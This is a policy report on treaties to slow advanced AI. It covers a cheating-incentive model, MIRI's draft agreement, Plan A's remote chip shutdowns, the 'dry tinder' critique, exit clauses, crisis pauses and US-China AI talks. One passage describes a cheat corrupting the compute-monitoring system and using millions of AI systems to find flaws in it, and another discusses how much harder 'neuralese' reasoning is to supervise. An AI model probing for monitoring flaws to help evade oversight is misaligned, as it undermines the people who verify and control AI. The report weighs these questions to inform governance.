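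The cheat could also refuse to sign any change to the rules. If the rules expired unless every member renewed them, it could shut down everyone else's chips by withholding its signature. Members could avoid this by letting the old rules continue with fewer signatures, but the cheat might then keep using old rules that the others had replaced.

If a member could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the limits for just a few hours, retaliation would come too late. Chips that block computation beyond the limits would be safer in that case. Aarne and Petrie considered such a rapid gain implausible in 2025, but a large enough compute overhang could make it plausible.

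### How much temptation could an agreement withstand?

Aarne and Petrie also model two rival blocs that have an agreement and are tempted to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

The cheat's chance of winning here assumes that no catastrophe occurs. The table applies the formula to several cases.

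| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, the prize is 1.5 and the risk is 10%, so a government would cheat only if it were about 75% sure of winning. They think rapid detection could keep its chance of winning close to 50%.

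A breakthrough could raise both the leader's chance of winning and how much it values winning. If winning seemed three times as good as keeping the agreement, a government would cheat even with only a 50% chance of winning. Faster detection couldn't deter it unless the other members could do something worse for it than join the race. The model also treats defeat by another country as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, and that real governments may therefore find cheating more tempting.

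### MIRI's draft agreement

Another approach is to stop the race before anyone gets close to winning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft that MIRI released in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

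The draft sets these main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling that MAGIC would impose outside its laboratory.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation.

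The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that this ban is controversial, but think it necessary because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. A breakthrough could make that happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress.

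Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Still, the limits on research would probably be the easiest part of the agreement to violate in secret.

Another objection is that a member with plenty of chips could break out too quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the chips so that people can go on using AI safely, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. They acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing has the will to sign yet. Governments could also lose that will after signing, once enforcement demanded more of them, as happened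 with North Korea's neighbours.

In this draft, a shared project comes last. Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition might lift its restrictions once several conditions were met, including a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

### Plan A: more chips, slower software

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, became widely known for AI 2027, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding that outcome, told as a story in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

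Under Plan A, a joint regime over national laboratories, each government would regulate its own companies and let the other check the results. According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, countries would first declare their compute and pause all new training, then resume under joint rules after long negotiations.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments would control the chips. They would order designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check compliance. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could inspect. Monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. It should add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026)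 summary of an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Companies would have to publish how they trained their models, but their customers' conversations would stay private. This would make it hard to conceal a breakthrough at a declared site and let followers catch up. A consortium of governments would then decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release, which could be very valuable but would make safety tests less reliable. Companies around the world quickly notice the work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other, and Xi eventually accepts a ban that covers both countries.

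Finally, the two governments would hold back software but let companies keep adding chips. Kokotajlo's team prefers to improve AI through hardware partly because published algorithms will reach secret projects, while chips in inspected data centres won't. A very large model that reasons in words is also easier to supervise than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read.

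Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and use that AI to study how to make superintelligence safe.

### Could a country cheat with hidden chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

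The project also estimates that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which allows a rough check. By this rule, a secret project with a hundredth of the leader's chips would take 25 years to do what the leader could do in one. If the leader held a fifth of the world's chips, a hidden stock of 1.5% of the world's chips would be about a thirteenth of the leader's, and the same work would take only about six years. The scenario assumes a smaller hidden stock, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s in a world with 200 million. Against the same leader, that stock would take about 21 years.

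A secret project could go faster if it found a method that needed few chips, or if companies elsewhere published one. The continual-learning work in the scenario would have helped hidden projects even if every legal laboratory had obeyed the ban. The passage of time therefore helps cheats, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish within about ten years.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

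By 2040, the compute overhang in declared data centres could be more dangerous than any hidden chips. Kokotajlo wants to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, the world would return roughly to where it was before.

Plan A's deterrent is mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, similar to the signed messages in Bostrom's proposal. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. Both governments would have agreed to be vulnerable, whereas under MAIM a government would have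 to find a way to sabotage its rival.

Each country would keep an exempt reserve of chips in storage, and these reserves would be split among countries in roughly the same proportions as compute was before the deal. Destroying all other chips would therefore restore the old balance of hardware, but everyone would still have the algorithms that companies had published in the meantime.

### The "dry tinder" objection

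Forethought sympathises with Plan A but thinks the growth in compute could make a breakdown much more dangerous. It compares the new chips to dry tinder in a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. If the fire gets in, the tinder will make it spread much faster.

In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows at the same rate for one more year and then more slowly, increasing roughly another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast by 2033 and 25 × 25 = 625 times as fast by 2040, which Forethought rounds to 600. The table applies these speedups to an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

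| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The figure for 2040 is very uncertain. The scenario's supplement gives a range of 0.1–0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the slower period. The low end implies an explosion of about a day and a half, and the high end about five hours. The fivefold rule may also not hold over such a large increase, because some training steps have to happen one after another and adding chips eventually stops making them faster. But even if the explosion were ten times slower than the rule implies, it would take about six days in 2040, and few governments could agree on a military attack in that time.

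Dangerous algorithms would accumulate as well, because companies could publish them but not use them. A country that left the agreement could then apply every banned method at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an uncontrolled race were almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make the outcome worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest it might, Plan A could supply the compute needed for one.

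### Detecting and destroying in time

Suppose inspectors needed three days to confirm a violation and the rival took four more to decide and attack. In 2033, the attack would come about a week before the explosion finished, but in 2040 it would come days afterwards.

Forethought imagines a cheat that corrupts the monitoring system, starts its intelligence explosion in secret, and keeps copying the newest weights and methods to a safe place. If its rival destroyed the data centres halfway through, the cheat would still have a head start in rebuilding. It might also use millions of AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for such flaws, but admits that inspectors need similar research to find and fix them.

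The cheat could also defend its data centres by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in the chips and sending troops to guard the sites. Banning a country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres would help.

Deterring a breakout gets harder when a third power catches up. If Europe did, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone, and would have to trust China to help, or at least not to join the breakout. This problem would be larger in a shared project with many members.

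### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought worries most about whether a government would decide to destroy another's data centres. Plan A needs a government that will attack even though it knows it will suffer the same damage. The usual comparison with nuclear deterrence is therefore discouraging, because nuclear deterrence persuades governments not to attack. By the same logic, China would hold back from destroying American data centres because the United States could destroy China's in return.

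Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040. Under Plan A, it would have 35% of the world's compute and China would have 20%. The United States would hold 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. If the two sides destroyed all compute except the stored chips, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, and China would be even less likely to win the race that followed. It would have a reason to attack only if it feared uncontrolled superintelligence more than it feared an American victory.

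Destroying only data centres wouldn't be enough, because a country with automated factories could replace them quickly. Plan A would therefore confine chip factories and robots to zones that the rival could also destroy. By the late 2030s, those zones could contain most of the physical economy. Nvidia lobbied hard for permission to sell chips to China, and many more companies would fight a decision to sacrifice most of the economy.

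Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but nobody could correct a mistake. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 70%. At 0.1% a month, it would still be 11%. These rates are illustrative, and no government could measure the real one without years of experience. Stopping the "continue" messages for a few days would be a more forgiving first response, because the messages could start again.

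### False alarms and other motives

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, stresses that the warning of an intelligence explosion would be unclear. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides in a nuclear stand-off know that, but the evidence of an intelligence explosion might be a judgment by experts who often disagree. A government would also suspect that its rival might destroy compute for other reasons. China could destroy everyone's compute if it thought the United States depended on AI more than China did, or an erratic president could do so on impulse. Washington might even welcome a false alarm, since it would have a larger share of the surviving chips.

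According to the same critique, the scenario lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the continual-learning example, the two leaders bargain and threaten until one gives way. Governments would be reluctant to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would resolve an ordinary disagreement.

One of the plan's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to add and would gladly adopt a better one. He thinks published research and a mutual threat would still improve on an unregulated race. That may be true once the deal is running, but the critic argues that the missing rules could stop governments from signing it. Their absence would also be a serious problem in a breakthrough, because the members would have to invent a procedure during the crisis.

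### Fewer chips, slower software

Forethought tentatively favours the opposite starting point, in which governments stop building new AI data centres and chip factories but let software improve slowly. If the agreement then broke down, there would be much less compute for a sudden intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project considers this approach competitive with its own, and one of its researchers says it would be easier to enforce.

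The main disadvantage is the risk to safety. Developers would have to get more ability out of limited hardware, and might turn to models that reason in neuralese. New algorithms could also leak to secret projects. Forethought proposes limiting leaks through better security and by favouring methods that work only on very large numbers of chips or on the hardware that legal projects use.

Its strongest argument is that governments that limit hardware first could change their minds later. If slow software progress turned out to be too risky, they could add chips, though that would take a while. If they had already built thousands of data centres and then found that detection was too slow, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property to reverse course. This seems a good reason for a project that fears a sudden breakthrough to start with hardware limits. The limits would lengthen every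 member's breakout time, even after an unexpected discovery, although an algorithm that needed few chips would still be dangerous.

### Would the two governments sign?

Plan A relies on China's fear of falling behind. The critique doubts that Beijing would accept such an intrusive deal because of an American lead of about eight months, given China's strength in manufacturing, energy and robotics. A reply to the critique concedes that the argument would be weaker if China caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Its author thinks the side that is falling behind generally wants an agreement more than the leader does.

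That is a problem after a breakthrough, because the leader's consent is the hardest to get and keep. Plan A would ask the United States to publish its methods and let China narrow the gap in chips. Forethought fears that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of dominating the world than it does today. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

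Governments could also lose support at home because of inspection. The equipment that lets foreign auditors check a data centre could let officials read what citizens ask their AI systems, and according to the critique, governments would probably drop the plan's privacy protections. The plan's author replies that the plan could keep many more conversations private and still work.

The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the American ones would slow both. Washington wouldn't have long to persuade Beijing, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the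 United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

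## Which rules for exit and crises would help?

Destroying data centres would be a last resort. Long before that, members of a shared project would need to know how a partner could lawfully leave and what everyone had to do in the first days after an alarming advance. Older treaties contain many exit rules but fewer rules for responding to a technological shock.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

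Most modern arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It usually has to give a few months' notice and explain the events, but the other members can't overrule its judgement. A breakthrough would easily qualify, since the member that made it could say that sharing the new system would put its security at risk, and another member could say the same about staying tied to a partner that had become so much stronger.

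Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier treaty arrangements to see how an agreement limiting AI might end. None states conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The table lists six treaties from his survey.

| Treaty | Notice required | What members have done |
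|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
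| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States has left twice |

The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for a leading member withdrawing to escape a treaty's limits. It restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the United States, which had the better technology, wanted to build them. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Russia called this a mistake but signed a new arms treaty with the United States before the six months ended. It stayed calm because its missiles could still overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build. Members of an AI project that fell behind the leader might not have similar protection.

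In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, but it did not withdraw from the treaty. This exposed a gap in exit clauses. The leading member of an AI project could likewise turn inspectors away while keeping its seat and its votes. The founders could prevent this by treating any suspension as notice of withdrawal.

### Would a breakthrough cancel the members' promises?

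If a treaty says nothing about leaving, members generally can't leave without everyone's consent, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. This default comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which also has a rule for surprises. Under Article 62, a state may withdraw because of a "fundamental change of circumstances" only if:

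- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty.

The United States never ratified the Convention, but the rule is also customary law, which applies even to states that have signed nothing. According to Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, states may invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances. Hungary invoked it after abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, arguing partly that environmental knowledge had advanced. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument, finding that such advances were not completely unforeseen.

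A leader would probably fail for the same reason. States would found a shared project largely because they expected AI to advance quickly, and a treaty with rules for breakthroughs would prove that they had foreseen one. The leader could reply that nobody had foreseen an advance of this size. It would have a better argument on the third condition, since a promise to share an office assistant would have become a promise to share a powerful weapon. But Article 62 doesn't protect a state whose own breach caused the change, so a leader that made its advance in a forbidden secret programme could not rely on it.

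Finke thinks the article would more plausibly apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But that change is also easy to foresee. No court would decide whether the article applied within the few weeks that mattered, so members would do better to write their own exit clause.

### What would four months' notice buy?

Finke recommends letting members withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. He assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO that limits the compute used to train a model, with no technical means for them to switch off one another's chips. He worries that an outside state that was far behind could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre for them. A member would need to be free of the limit before the data centre was ready. He chose four months because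 one frontier data centre took only about that long to build, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months.

A four-month notice period is fairly short. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

This reasoning applies to a member that wants to leave because of an outsider, but the partners of a departing leader would prefer a longer notice period. If the leader kept to the rules during that period, a nine-month breakout would take 13 months from the day it gave notice. A leader that planned to cheat would start work first and give notice late, or not at all.

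Faster progress makes the four months much more dangerous if the leader can keep improving its AI during that time. The table below assumes that the leader starts seven months ahead and that the followers continue at the old pace.

| Leader's speed | Progress in four months, measured at the old pace | Gap when the notice period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 11 months |
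| 5 times | 20 months | 23 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 43 months |

If the leader's research ran at five times the old speed, a follower would go from seven months behind to almost two years behind while the leader was still formally a member. A 24-day notice period would limit the leader to four months' worth of ordinary progress, but few governments could organise a response that quickly. Changing the length of the period therefore doesn't help much. It would be more useful to bar the leader from using its new system for AI research until the period ended, and to keep inspectors on site to check.

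Finke's derivation also depends on the pace of progress. He points out that construction could be faster if a smaller data centre were enough to reach the limit. A member worried about an outsider would then find four months too long.

### Should leaving be easy?

The right to withdraw can encourage states to join a treaty, and Finke refers to Koremenos and Nau for a full discussion. A government that signs before anyone knows who will lead takes a smaller risk if it can leave later. Finke expects governments to change their minds about risks and benefits faster in AI than in other fields, so they would probably want a plausible way out. Without one, a dissatisfied member might also be tempted to stay in the treaty and cheat.

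The right to withdraw is most valuable to the member that pulls ahead. A leader that left lawfully would damage its reputation less, and in Finke's scenario reputation is the main reason to comply. He wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. An American-led project that excluded China would have such an outsider from the first day.

Founders could permit exit but penalize it. In the earlier example, a leader gets 50 a year by staying and 90 by leaving. If leaving meant giving up shared chips and data worth 30 a year, its partners would need to threaten further losses of only 10 a year. Some duties could also outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, covers existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. An AI treaty could require a former member to keep sharing safety information or not to interfere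 with its partners' copies of old models. But these duties would be hard to enforce against a country that had all its chips at home.

Finke would also have the limits expire after five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing them, and if members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He notes that any fixed date has a weakness, because developers who expect no renewal will prepare for the expiry. They could build up a compute overhang and start racing the day the agreement ended.

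### The first days after an advance

Followers can't use any of these rules until they know about a breakthrough, so the project would need a duty to report one. Governments have accepted such duties for other emergencies. The Soviet Union waited two days to announce the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government has 24 hours to report a possible international health emergency once it has assessed the event. Radiation and disease eventually cross borders even if no government reports them, but an AI advance may leave no outside trace. The duty would therefore have to fall on developers as well as governments, and employees who reported an advance themselves would need protection.

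Members would also have to define a capability jump. A rise of five points over the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be a reasonable general trigger, since few new records have come close to that margin. That trigger would have missed the leap on ARC-AGI-3, though, so members would need separate triggers for skills such as cyberattack and AI research.

A report could trigger a pause, during which the developer would keep the model locked up and not use it to build a successor. The pause should be automatic, because a leader with enough votes could block a pause that required a vote. It should also be short, because outsiders could catch up in the meantime. In 30 days, an outsider seven months behind would close the gap by one month at the old pace, or by five months if it had also become five times as fast.

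An automatic pause between states has no close precedent. The nearest may be the informal halt to nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from late 1958. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The Americans were less well prepared and did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. A paused AI developer could also spend the month preparing to resume, so inspectors would have to watch its preparations as well as the model.

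Experts from several members would use the pause to test the system together. Joint technical bodies can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union had a standing commission to discuss compliance with the ABM Treaty. American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet government took six years to admit that it violated the treaty. The commission could discuss the radar but had no right to visit it. An AI project's treaty would need to guarantee assessors access to the model and set a deadline for their report.

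### Responses agreed in advance

The Iran deal contained an unusually strong automatic response to breaches. If a party complained of a serious breach and the dispute remained unsettled, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No great power could use its veto to protect Iran, which solved the problem that Baruch had raised in 1946. Yet Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism only in August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. They hesitated partly because using it would probably destroy what was left of the deal.

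A series of smaller steps would be easier to use. If a leader refused to admit the assessors, the other members could first cut off its access to shared data centres, which would take days. If it still refused two weeks later, they could suspend its share of the profits and its votes, and after another two weeks they could stop supplying it with chips. Each measure would end when the leader complied. But if members noticed a nine-month breakout after five months, working through all these steps would take one of the four months they had left.

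### Direct lines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took about half a day to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the next year. This "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters, so each side had a written text and time to translate it. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a US ship that Israel had attacked, not to join the war.

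In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to signal dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, even when relations were bad. Incidents became rarer but didn't stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

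Elmgren and Koh therefore suggest that civilian agencies run a channel for AI, with technical staff who exchange messages even when nothing is wrong. It would be voluntary and carry only facts about incidents, while accusations would go through other channels. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, based on the two countries' existing maritime consultations, in which they would also agree on definitions and review incidents afterwards.

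### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed until spring 2026, when alarm in both governments over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel.

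Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 25 September, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, as the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

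In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, in Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session promised for November, and neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open.

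Even a working channel might not cover a breakthrough. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent response. Under that definition, an American laboratory would not have to report a new model that worked as intended, though Beijing might find such a model more frightening than an accident. Nothing announced so far obliges either country to pause, admit inspectors or limit training. America's allies, the likely members of a shared project, are not part of the arrangement.

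In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. His example of an incident was an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. A threshold for accidents could later be a model for a threshold for capability jumps, but that would require much more from the leader. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends discussing red lines and limits on releases only after regular exchanges between experts have restored some trust.

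Trump has given Beijing mixed signals about how far he would go in regulating AI. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).
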